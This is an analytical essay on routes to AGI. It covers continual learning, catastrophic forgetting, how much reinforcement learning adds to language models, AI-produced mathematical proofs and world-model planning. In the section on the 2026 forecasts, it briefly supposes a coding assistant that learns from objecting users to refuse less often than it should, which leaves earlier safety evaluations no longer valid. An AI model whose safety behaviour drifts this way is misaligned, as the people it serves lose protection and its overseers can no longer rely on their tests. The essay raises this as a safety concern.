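Almost everyone in this dispute has money or a reputation at stake. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), has raised more than $7 billion and is valued at $32 billion, though it had released no notable model or paper by July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Investors have little reason to fund SSI or LeCun's AMI unless the leading companies' approach will fall short. NVIDIA says it invested in SSI after getting rare access to its secret research. That is a kind of outside endorsement, but NVIDIA now owns part of SSI and sells it chips.

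The defenders work for companies that sell language models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap" when the company launched it as the start of an "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). Transformer quotes two people who expected the problem of continual learning to be solved quickly, Dario Amodei and the researcher Sholto Douglas, both of Anthropic.

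Statements that go against a speaker's interest deserve more weight. Hassabis, whose company sells Gemini, says that reaching AGI will probably take another breakthrough or two, for example. Sutskever says that scaling won't stall, even though he raised billions for an alternative to it.

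## Whether language models can keep learning after training

Karpathy and Patel both see language models' inability to learn on the job as a major obstacle. If no language model can overcome this, the first AGI will probably need another kind of algorithm. Sceptics of language-model-based AGI lose one of their best arguments if ordinary engineering can fix the problem.

### Why a released model stops learning

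A released model's weights stay fixed, so anything it learns afterwards has to fit in its context window, the text it can take in at once. Researchers call learning from this text in-context learning. Once text leaves the window, the model retains nothing from it. The news site Transformer puts the window of Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro at about 2 million tokens, or 25 novels. Longer windows need much more computation because a standard transformer compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the text quadruples the comparisons.

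Engineers can keep training a model so that it learns more, but this can destroy what it already knows. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to a number and then to add two. As it learned the second set of sums, it lost the first, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. This happens because the same weights hold both skills, and training on the new examples changes the weights to reduce the error on those examples alone. The network usually has room for both skills. As *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) points out, a network that forgets one task while learning another can typically do both well if it trains on them together. Engineers can therefore mix old data with new to limit forgetting, but they have to repeat some of the old training every time.

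A network can also lose its ability to learn new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Nature* in 2024, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on a long series of tasks, each of which required it to tell two kinds of picture apart. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, no better than a much simpler single-layer network. Continual backprop, which regularly adds fresh units, prevented most of the decline. It is unclear how much the problem affects large language models. Companies already put one network through pretraining, fine-tuning and months of reinforcement learning, and it still learns at the end.

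### Byrnes's argument about imitation

In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, published in March 2026, Byrnes uses "continual learning" to mean acquiring new ways of thinking that build on each other, as a person does over a 20-year career, rather than just keeping track of new information. He argues that no set of notes could give a 15-year-old that person's expertise.

In Byrnes's main example, a reinforcement-learning program called a deep Q network starts with random weights and teaches itself the Atari game Breakout over a million rounds of practice. Engineers train a transformer on this whole process to predict the program's next move, then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. Over the next 10 million moves, the deep Q network would keep finding better strategies, but Byrnes expects that the transformer would not.

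The transformer can keep up only if its activations (the temporary numbers it computes as it reads) reproduce the effects of millions of changes to the learner's weights. An imitator with unlimited computing power could search all possible programs until it found the learner's algorithm, but a real transformer is limited to the closest approximation its layers can compute. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm does after millions of steps is to run it for that many steps, which is no longer imitation.

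Some researchers report training networks to imitate a learning process, a technique called algorithm distillation. For each result, Byrnes asks whether the trained network ever does better than the best play in its training data. One commenter offered a paper that seemed to show this, then conceded having misread the graph. Another built a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, and trained it to imitate a rule for choosing among slot machines over 50 rounds. The network kept learning until the 100th round. A network with fixed weights can therefore keep applying a learning rule for somewhat longer than it was trained to, but this rule only requires tracking how often each machine was tried and what it paid.

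In the comments under the post, Byrnes distinguished the claim in his title, which is only about imitation, from several broader beliefs. He also believes that no other training, including RLVR, can teach a frozen network to learn in this way. His broadest belief is that a closed group of language models could never work new and useful concepts into its own weights, even with a program that kept retraining them. He did not argue for this broadest belief in the post, and he accepts that such a program would be real continual learning if it worked. The post also does not claim that language models can't reach superintelligence.

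The title claim is probably right, but it rules out little. A company can write a program that collects a model's experience and trains the model on it, and the argument about imitation gives no reason to think this would fail.

### Whether notes can replace new weights

The belief about frozen networks matters more in practice, because agents in 2026 mostly handle long jobs by writing notes. Byrnes proposes testing it by training a language model on data that excludes linear algebra and everything that depends on it. The model would then be given several linear algebra textbooks in its context window and asked hard questions that the books don't answer directly.

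He predicts that the model would fail because its weights would stay the same as it read. Eigenvectors make no sense to someone who doesn't understand matrix multiplication, which makes no sense without matrices. A student gets through this material over weeks or months because her brain changes as she reads, so a page that baffled her in the first week is clear in the fifth.

Byrnes's reason is that a transformer can take only a limited number of steps in sequence before it must output a token. It passes each token through a stack of layers, and information only moves upwards, so layer 4 can use what layer 3 computed about earlier tokens, but not what layer 7 did. A model with 100 layers therefore gets about 100 steps in each trip through the stack, called a forward pass. Byrnes thinks that understanding eigenvectors from scratch takes more steps than that.

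A commenter replied that the model gets around this limit by writing. Because it reads its own output, 30,000 tokens of reasoning give it 3 million sequential steps. It could write itself an explanation of matrices, and the activations it stored for that passage would then work much like updated weights. Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain good explanations, and that the model's notes only add more text. The model would still have to make sense of all of it in a single forward pass before choosing its next word.

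Three million steps ought to be enough, so the dispute is about how much information carries over from one pass to the next. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while the network's internal state consists of many thousands of numbers. The definition of a matrix is easy to pass on in text because it takes only a sentence, but an experienced mathematician's sense of which approach will work may be very hard to write down. That sense is a large part of what Byrnes means by understanding.

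The commenter agreed that existing models would fail the experiment, but said reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, and to notice when an explanation hadn't worked and try another. Someone else suggested letting the first layer read the last layer's activations from the previous token, which would remove the bottleneck. Byrnes accepts that a network with a large enough running memory could in principle imitate another learning algorithm, but doubts that anyone could train one to do so or afford to run it.

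The commenter also asked how much work needs this kind of learning, since language models already know the concepts of most fields. Byrnes had cited a view among mathematicians that the models, despite their successes, had not produced useful new concepts. That evidence has weakened since March. In May an AI disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős that had stood for 80 years. According to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan called the result a genuine conceptual advance because the AI introduced some small new abstractions, and he added that it also drew together ideas already in the literature. The Riemann proof may contain larger abstractions, but nobody understands it well enough yet to know.

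### Models trained only on old text

Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes proposed it, but several groups have trained models only on text written up to a given date. These models have to be trained from scratch because, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains, telling a modern model to ignore what it knows about later events doesn't reliably work.

The closest test so far uses Python, a programming language that appeared in 1991. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe models they trained only on English text from before 1931. They showed each model a few Python functions, then gave it 100 tries at each new programming problem. For comparison, they also trained models with the same design on modern web pages, which include code.

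The models trained on old text did far worse than their twins. Levine and colleagues report that every correct program was either one simple line or a small change to an example. In the most impressive case, a model was given a function that encoded a message by shifting its letters, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Scores rose slowly but steadily as the models grew.

This fits Byrnes's prediction, though the test was an easy one for his theory to pass. The largest model, talkie, has only 13 billion weights, and a handful of functions teaches much less than a textbook. If he is right, larger versions should still make only shallow edits. A version that learned to write original 50-line programs would be strong evidence against him, provided its training data contained no modern text. Talkie's training data did contain some, since the model contains information about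 the United Nations and the division of Germany after 1945. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes one way to check for modern text, by questioning a model about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 to see whether its knowledge stops at the right date.

Other researchers have asked such models to make discoveries, which is harder than learning from a book. Michael Hla trained one, Machina Mirabilis, on pre-1900 text and described to it the experiments that led to quantum theory. 张 reports that it mostly failed and imitated the language of old physics, though it once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the right idea. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models can't form the new premises such discoveries need, and proposes grounding the models in world models. Machina Mirabilis's failure is poor evidence that language models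 can't form such premises, since it is a small model and nearly all physicists in 1900 failed as well.

### Ways to update a model in use

The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) classifies continual-learning methods by when learning happens, where the system stores the result, and what drives the update. Most of the disagreement is about where the result is stored. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) counts an agent as learning continually if experience changes its weights, its saved files, or both. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) counts only changes to the weights. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) is stricter in other ways. It requires that the learner get no signal when a new task begins, keep updating throughout, and never be reset, which excludes a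 chatbot that starts each conversation afresh.

Memory files, the notes that agents keep between jobs, don't change the model's weights. They take little compute, are private to one user and are easy to correct. Developers could train models to write better notes by giving them two related tasks in a row and rewarding success on both.

Test-time training changes some weights while the model reads. In one version, the system adjusts them to fit the current document and then resets them, so nothing lasts. Google's Titans, which dates from December 2024, keeps the main network frozen and adds a small memory network that updates as it goes. Leaving out a term that carries over earlier surprises, its weights M change at each step by

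M ← (1 − α)M − η∇L

where L is the memory's error on the latest input, ∇L shows how each weight affects that error, η sets how fast the memory learns and α how fast it forgets. A surprising input produces a large error and so a large change.

Google's Nested Learning, from November 2025, extends this to a hierarchy in which some weights change quickly and others slowly. Its test model, HOPE, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks. But HOPE has at most 1.3 billion weights, and the benchmarks did not test whether it could learn new skills in realistic settings. Bing Liu, who co-wrote the textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Google was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". Ali Behrouz, the paper's lead author, doubted that his method was enough by itself.

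Self-adapting models write their own training material. In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model write out the implications of a passage and train on them. They used reinforcement learning to improve what it wrote. The model then answered 47.0% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage itself. As the model trained on more passages, it forgot earlier ones.

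Other methods limit forgetting by changing less of the network. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix W and learns a small correction BA that is added to it. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries. With B at 4,096 by 16 and A at 16 by 4,096, the two together have about 131,000, less than 1% as many. Training the correction still takes time, so in February 2026 the Tokyo company Sakana AI introduced Doc-to-LoRA, in which a second network generates the correction from a document immediately. Byrnes doesn't count this as continual learning in his sense. A commenter wondered whether much larger corrections, applied repeatedly, might qualify, but nobody has shown that they would.

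In 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta measured how much a language model's forgetting depends on which weights are trained. They taught a model new facts and then retested it on general knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% when they trained all the weights, by 71% with LoRA, and by 11% when they updated only the few memory slots most relevant to the new facts. The model learned the new facts equally well with all three methods. So changing a language model's weights need not make it forget much, at least when it is learning facts.

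Companies can also retrain a whole model often. Cursor updates Composer every five hours, the fastest known example. A reader of Byrnes's post suggested treating a line of models as the learner, since each version gains from the failures of the one before. Another reader estimated that 10 million tokens would hold about a year of a teacher's speech. An agent could therefore learn within a very long context for some months, until its developer trained the next version on the useful parts. However, much of what a new employee has to learn is in internal records that many businesses would refuse to hand over for this.

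All these methods work on language models, so any that matures will help the language-model route. A later section covers whether a heavily modified system would still count as part of that route.

### Eight methods compared on the same tests

Developers usually test each method differently, so the results are hard to compare. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026), a study led from UC Berkeley, tested eight methods on the same sequences of tasks, mostly using Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

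After each stage, the researchers tested the model on every stage. If R(i, k) is its accuracy on stage k after it has trained on stages 1 to i, and there are K stages, then forgetting shows up in

BWT = average over k < K of [ R(K, k) − R(k, k) ]

If a model scored 70% on a task just after learning it and 40% at the end, that task contributes −30 points. A matching measure, forward transfer, shows whether earlier learning helped with later tasks. It compares the model's accuracy on a stage just before training on it with its accuracy on that stage at the start.

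Four of the methods account for most of the findings. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and ACE keeps a playbook of advice, so neither changes the weights. SDFT trains all the weights but pulls the model towards its own previous answers. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method, common in RLVR, that scores answers in groups.

| What changed between stages | What worked | What went wrong |
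|---|---|---|
| The task: using tools, then finance, then biology | SDFT ended at or above its starting score on all three | GEPA gained almost 40% on finance, then lost nearly all of it during biology |
| Facts in Wikipedia, over four snapshots | GRPO averaged 1.6 points above the untrained model | SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
| The stock market, in company filings from 2015 to 2020 | SDFT reached about 62% when predicting share prices in later years | GRPO, GEPA and ACE got worse at later years |
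| A Gmail account, through the agent's own actions | ACE raised success on three-step jobs from 32.4% to 46.5% | Success was close to zero on ten-step jobs |

SDFT kept old skills because it resists change, which also made it handle changed facts badly. GEPA took in changed facts best because it could write them into the instructions, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO needed a clean reward, which share prices don't provide. SDFT's 62% should be treated with some caution, because by the end of the sequence only a year or two of later filings remained to test it on.

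The Gmail jobs come closest to real use, because each step depends on earlier ones, as when the agent creates a label, renames it and then applies it to an email. The small model failed every job longer than one step before ordinary fine-tuning, and completed 40% of the three-step jobs afterwards. But it learned by imitating a stronger agent's successful examples, so the result is little evidence about whether a model can learn from its own experience.

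The researchers conclude that changing the instructions alone is not enough in most of these settings, which supports Byrnes's claim that the weights must change. They found no method that handled every kind of change. They also caution that larger models, or models that reason before answering, might behave differently. Frontier models in 2026 are larger and reason before answering. None of the tests required a model to build a new body of concepts, so the study does not address Byrnes's deeper objection.

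### How the 2026 forecasts turned out

In August 2025 Amodei said Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". He gave no deadline, but his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer. Amodei has also suggested that longer context windows might be enough, in which case he could be right without any change to how weights work.

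Whether Douglas's forecast was right depends on what counts as a "satisfying" solution, which he didn't define. In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative noted that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models, and as far as public announcements show, that was still true in early December. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had released much stronger models during the year, but none that changed its own weights as people used it. If a satisfying solution means a model that gets better at one person's job from month to month, as an employee does, Douglas was wrong, barring a surprise in the last weeks of the year. If good notes and frequent new versions are enough, he was partly right. Patel's more modest forecast of a first version in 2026 has been more accurate, provided that Composer counts as one.

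Companies might have better methods for continual learning than they have released. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning in the weights may be closer than most people assume, and there are safety reasons to hold it back. Evaluators test a fixed model, and their results stop applying once its weights change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a coding assistant that learns from users who object when it refuses a request. Most of them have honest reasons, so over thousands of conversations it learns to refuse less often, even when it should refuse. Still, a model that learned a firm's work as reliably as a new employee would be worth a great deal, and its developer could sell private copies to selected customers under close supervision. No company had announced such a product by December 2026.

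## Whether reinforcement learning takes language models beyond human text

A language model that only imitated people would struggle to get far beyond what people have written. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) could remove that limit, because it can reward an attempt that no person would have made. But it might mostly make models more reliable at using what they learned from text, in which case human knowledge would still limit them.

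Byrnes thinks reinforcement learning mostly makes language models more reliable. In July 2026 he wrote that imitation contributes far more than reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). He accepts that RLVR is very useful and that companies will do more of it. But he expects language models to do best on tasks such as debugging, where they can copy human concepts and worked examples and software can check the results. He knows of no case in which RLVR alone took a language model far from anything people had already thought about.

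### How much a reward can teach

In pretraining, the model gets a correction at every token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that each token supplies up to 16 bits of information early on, and about 3 bits for most of the training. In RLVR, a model may write 10,000 tokens and find out only whether its final answer was right. If it succeeds with probability p, that result carries on average

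H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. Patel's estimate of one bit per attempt is therefore the most that a pass-or-fail result can carry, and it applies only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1%, the result carries 0.08 bits. So 10,000 tokens of pretraining supply about 30,000 bits, and 10,000 tokens of RLVR supply one at best. For an agent task that takes a million tokens, the ratio is 3 million to one. Nor does the result show which of the model's steps was the mistake.

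Byrnes infers that even if RLVR used half of all training computation, it might supply only 0.01% of the information. But a small amount of information can matter a great deal. A reader pointed out that a complete reinforcement-learning program fits in about 500 lines of Python, or roughly 160,000 bits. Ten million RLVR attempts could supply up to 10 million bits, which is enough in principle to encode a general method of reasoning. Byrnes can't easily dismiss this argument, because his own case for brain-like AGI depends on a compact algorithm making an enormous difference.

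Another reader asked why companies would use perhaps a fifth of their training computation on RLVR if it teaches models so little. Byrnes answered that RLVR makes a small change that the companies badly want. A company that is behind can get the same change with little computation by training its model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, but the leading company has no stronger model to imitate.

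He also expects RLVR to account for a tiny share of the changes to a model's weights. A third reader noted that this doesn't follow from the information estimate, because one successful attempt changes the weights a little for every token in it, much as pretraining on that text would. One of the experiments below provides better evidence by measuring this directly in small models.

Byrnes's other argument is that models still reason in readable language. RLVR usually rewards only the final answer, so it doesn't train models to keep their reasoning readable. If it had transformed the models, he would expect their reasoning to look like random tokens. A reader objected that readable notes can leave out much of the new thinking behind them. Mathematicians often describe an insight as a feeling they can't put into words, yet they write it up in ordinary terms. Byrnes replied by describing a teenager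 in her first number theory class who becomes an expert in advanced mathematics. Her later notes would baffle her younger self, even the parts in plain words, so he thinks RLVR has changed language models much less than those years changed her. This is reasonable evidence against a total transformation, but it doesn't rule out that models have learned a few important new habits of thought.

### Experiments on small models

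Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave open models many tries at the same problems before and after RLVR. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each try, its chance of solving it within k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in only 1% of tries has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. Hundreds of tries therefore show which problems a model can solve at all, while a single try mostly measures its reliability.

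In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the RLVR-trained models did better on a single try, but their base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 tries than its RLVR-trained version. In one training run, single-try success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while success within 256 tries fell. RLVR had made the model more reliable overall but unable to solve some problems it could solve before.

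Yue and colleagues read the base model's working on 25 hard problems from one benchmark and found at least one sound argument for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. They also found that training a small model to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, did extend the range of problems it could solve. They conclude that imitation can add new reasoning where reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can't, but DeepSeek-R1 had itself learned to reason partly through reinforcement learning.

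NVIDIA researchers reported the opposite result in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights using reinforcement learning for an unusually long time, and found many tasks where the base model failed on every attempt and the trained model succeeded on every attempt. Byrnes is open to the idea but isn't convinced that they proved it.

In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had base models answer mathematics problems and checked, at each position in the text, whether an RL-trained version of the same model ranked a different next token first. The two models differed at only 1% to 4% of positions, mostly where the base model's prediction was very uncertain. Where they differed, the RL-trained model's top token ranked about second in the base model on average. It fell outside the base model's top five at no more than 0.12% of positions.

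When the researchers replaced the base model's token with the RL-trained model's first choice wherever the two disagreed, they recovered the whole gain from reinforcement learning. This result was guaranteed, because the procedure reproduces the trained model's answer word for word. Their test with LoRA, the small add-on correction described earlier, is more informative. A correction equal to less than 0.5% of the model's weights, trained on 100 problems, matched the RL-trained model's accuracy. So for these models, Byrnes is right that reinforcement learning made a small change.

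Akgül and colleagues built a cheap training method that samples 20 attempts at each of 150 problems and keeps 50 problems that the model solved on some attempts but not others. It then adjusts the model only at points where the model was uncertain. Training a 32-billion-weight model this way cost $25, and the model averaged 44.0% on six mathematics benchmarks. A version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning averaged 43.6% and cost an estimated $103,000. The researchers call their method free of reinforcement learning, but the model still learns from which of its own attempts succeeded.

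All these models have between 0.6 billion and 32 billion weights, and they are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Frontier companies now train much larger models on tasks that take hours, and outsiders can't compare those companies' base models with the finished ones.

### A problem with 20 steps

Byrnes uses an example to explain his doubts about NVIDIA's result. Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. Its chance of solving the problem is 0.1^20, or 10^−20. At a million attempts a second, it would need about 3 million years on average to succeed once. If RLVR raises its success rate to 95% a step, it would solve the problem 36% of the time.

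A researcher who tested both models would conclude that RLVR had created an ability from nothing. Yet the base model already knew every step and simply chose it too rarely. The same improvement looks quite different on shorter problems:

| Steps in the problem | Base model, one try | Base model, 256 tries | After RLVR, one try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 92% | 90% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 23% | 86% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.3% | 77% |
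| 20 | 10^−20 | practically zero | 36% |

The base model seems able to solve all the two-step problems that the trained model can, as Yue and colleagues found, but none of the 20-step problems, as NVIDIA found. Both results could come from the same process, so success rates alone can't show whether RLVR taught the model something new.

RLVR couldn't start with the 20-step problem, because the model would never earn a reward. It could start with two-step problems, where at least one attempt in a group of 16 succeeds about 15% of the time, and move to longer ones as the model improved.

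Whether a solution was "already in" the base model also depends on how many tries a researcher allows. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution. Byrnes prefers to measure in bits how much each stage of training raises the chance of success. In an invented example, imitation raises it from almost nothing to 0.1%, a gain of 322 bits, and RLVR then raises it to 90%, a gain of about 10. In the 20-step problem, RLVR contributes more, about 65 bits. Imitation would still contribute far more than RLVR, because a network with random weights would have a much smaller chance than 10^−20 of writing a long solution. These counts measure where the ability came from, but someone who needs the problem solved cares more that the base model would take millions of years to solve it.

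### New concepts and new combinations in mathematics

If RLVR only makes familiar steps more reliable, language models should produce long and surprising combinations of known ideas, but few new concepts. Byrnes contrasts these models with AlphaZero, which surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in training runs of at most a few days. He argues that mathematicians can follow an AI-found proof using background they already have or can get from textbooks that people wrote, so studying it is not like spending years learning a new subject.

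He was thinking mainly of the disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May 2026. Quanta Magazine calls the result innovative because it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Physics World quotes the number theorist Arul Shankar as saying that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas", though the remark comes from OpenAI's own announcement. These judgements are compatible, since seeing that two distant subjects belong together can take great ingenuity. In August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) sorted AI's advances so far into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques, which is close to Byrnes's view.

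One result that month fits his view less well. Anthropic published a paper by Claude on the Riemann zeta function, which the Riemann hypothesis is about. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that the paper seemed to provide one.

The best-understood major case is the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, by OpenAI's AI in October. Mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that those who worked through the proof instead found hidden connections between old concepts. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof partly relies on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". This supports Byrnes's account of how the models work, but it also shows that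 known ideas can take a model much further than experts had thought.

Language models can also produce results that contradict what experts believe. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, as Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), so multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so a model that only repeated their view would have been wrong. On the same day OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which Kalai discusses in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026). The conjecture held that a fairly short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. However, familiar tools can produce unexpected answers, so neither result shows by itself that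 the AI had a new concept.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to judge. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) locates the difficulty in one bound on certain sums over the prime numbers. The proof gets this bound by chaining theta lifts, a known device for turning one kind of highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over numbers up to x, the chain has about √x links, so a sum up to a million needs about 1,000 links. Alpöge says that Claude suggested this length. He also says that the lifts imitate a feature of an older argument that worked for a related problem but had no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. He had steered Claude towards the approach by combining two ideas in a simpler setting, and he calls some of the ideas there new.

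In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador writes that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. He had software sort the steps of five computer-checked proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof covered the equivalent of 12 fields, more than any of the other proofs, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields. This is good evidence of the proof's breadth, but the method can't detect a new concept, because the software had to assign every step to an existing field.

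Any verdict is provisional while so few people understand the proof. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". In *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, Holtz (2026) gives a short derivation of the hypothesis from a bound on a sum over primes, but does not derive all the arithmetic behind that bound. If the proof contains a new concept, it is most likely in that arithmetic. If mathematicians eventually simplify the arithmetic into theory they already know, Byrnes's account will have held up in the hardest case so far. His account will look much weaker if they have to learn a new theory from the proof and then use it elsewhere.

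Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be mathematics' equivalent of Move 37, AlphaGo's most famous move against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human would play that move at about one in 10,000. Someone sampling moves from a perfect imitator of human players would probably have seen it within 10,000 tries, but the imitator could not have identified it as the right move. Commentators still consider Move 37 creative, and a proof made of familiar steps could be creative in the same way.

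### Where human knowledge would still be a limit

Language models could reach AGI as defined here without ever inventing a deep concept. The definition requires the abilities of a capable person, and most capable people never add a concept to their field. The models would still need to be competent at many kinds of work, including work that no program can check.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) may be weakest at producing broad ability. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that reinforcement learning produces deep skill in narrow areas and much less breadth than pretraining. Its example is a DeepMind agent that was superhuman at Go but couldn't have played noughts and crosses. Pretraining improved models in thousands of subjects that nobody had targeted, whereas the gains from RLVR have come largely in subjects that companies chose for it. The results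 of late 2026 fit this pattern, since models can prove famous theorems but still fall short of Epoch AI's standard for its own staff.

The essay appeared in October 2025, when progress in pretraining had slowed and companies seemed likely to depend more and more on reinforcement learning. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen quickly since February 2026, so the stage that gives models their breadth is improving again. For work that can't be checked automatically, though, a model still has to rely largely on human text, and much of what a good manager or researcher knows has never been written down.

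## Planning with world models, and whether the two routes remain distinct

A system that can predict the results of its actions can try a plan in its model of the world before acting, so it depends less on what people have written down. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to plan this way, and several groups have built small systems that do. Language-model companies have started adding search and simulators to their systems, so the two routes may not stay separate.

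### The planning loop

Model-based planning repeats five steps. The system encodes what it observes as a list of numbers, predicts how those numbers would change under several candidate sequences of actions, and scores the predicted outcomes. It carries out the first action of the best sequence. Then it compares the real result with its prediction and corrects the model. A common score for a sequence of H actions is

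score = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r_H + γ^H v

where r₁ to r_H are the predicted rewards, v is an estimate of all the reward after that, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, uses this kind of score to play Go, chess and shogi without rules programmed into its planner. One network encodes the position. A second predicts the next encoded position and any reward after a given move, and a third estimates v and which moves are promising. In Go, MuZero runs about 800 simulations before each move and concentrates them on the lines that look best. It matched or beat AlphaZero, which had the exact rules, in all three games.

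DeepMind trained MuZero only to predict rewards, final results and good moves, so its encoding of a board position can leave out anything that doesn't affect those predictions. It doesn't have to show where the pieces are. This works for a program that can play millions of games, but an agent in a richer world earns rewards too rarely to learn everything from them. Later systems therefore get most of their training from predicting what they will observe next.

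### Dreamer and practice in imagination

*Minecraft*, a video game in which players dig for materials and build tools, has become a standard test of such systems. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to find a diamond. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that the third version of Dreamer was the first program to find diamonds from scratch, with no human examples. Every agent in the experiment found one within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at 20 steps a second.

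The fourth version, Dreamer 4, had to learn without playing the game, as a robot might have to learn before it is allowed near people. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, gave it 2,541 hours of recorded human play, including the players' key presses and mouse movements. It first learned to predict the video, then to imitate the players and predict when they would earn a reward. Finally, it practised by reinforcement learning inside its own predictions, starting from recorded scenes.

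In 1,000 hour-long test games, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found a diamond 0.7% of the time. An agent built on Gemma 3, a Google model pretrained on text and images, made the pickaxe in 11% of games and found no diamonds. Gemma 3 had far more pretraining than Dreamer 4, so for this kind of task, a model of the game helped more than general knowledge from the internet. But Gemma 3 is much smaller than a frontier model, and *Minecraft* depends more on quick visual control than office work does.

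The researchers gave Dreamer 4 a fixed sequence of intermediate tasks leading to the diamond, so it did not work out the long plan by itself. They did this because the agent gives little weight to distant rewards. With its discount factor (γ) of 0.997, a reward 1,000 steps (50 seconds) away counts for only 5% of its value, and a diamond some 24,000 steps away counts for practically nothing. The world model's memory is also short, at 9.6 seconds.

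Dreamer 4 trains a policy in its world model beforehand and then follows that policy without planning during play, whereas MuZero looks ahead before every move.

### LeCun's alternative to predicting every detail

Dreamer 4 predicts video in enough detail for a person to play inside it. LeCun thinks predicting that much detail wastes effort, since nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move and few plans depend on those movements. His joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts an encoding of the next observation instead of the observation, and learns an encoding that keeps the predictable parts of a scene. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes this as a shift from generative to predictive learning.

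The obvious danger is that the encoder will turn every scene into the same list of numbers. Prediction would then be perfect and useless, a failure called collapse. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, prevent it with a training loss of two parts,

loss = ‖ẑ − z‖² + λR

where ẑ is the predicted encoding, z the actual one, R a penalty that grows when the encodings fail to spread out in a bell-shaped distribution, and λ the weight of that penalty.

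The best-documented test on real robots used V-JEPA 2, which Meta built while LeCun was there. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) hid parts of more than a million hours of internet video and trained the model to predict the encodings of the missing parts. They then froze the encoder and trained a second network to predict how each movement of a robot arm changes the encoded scene, using 62 hours of video of an arm that people controlled remotely. This training used no rewards and no labels showing which attempts had succeeded.

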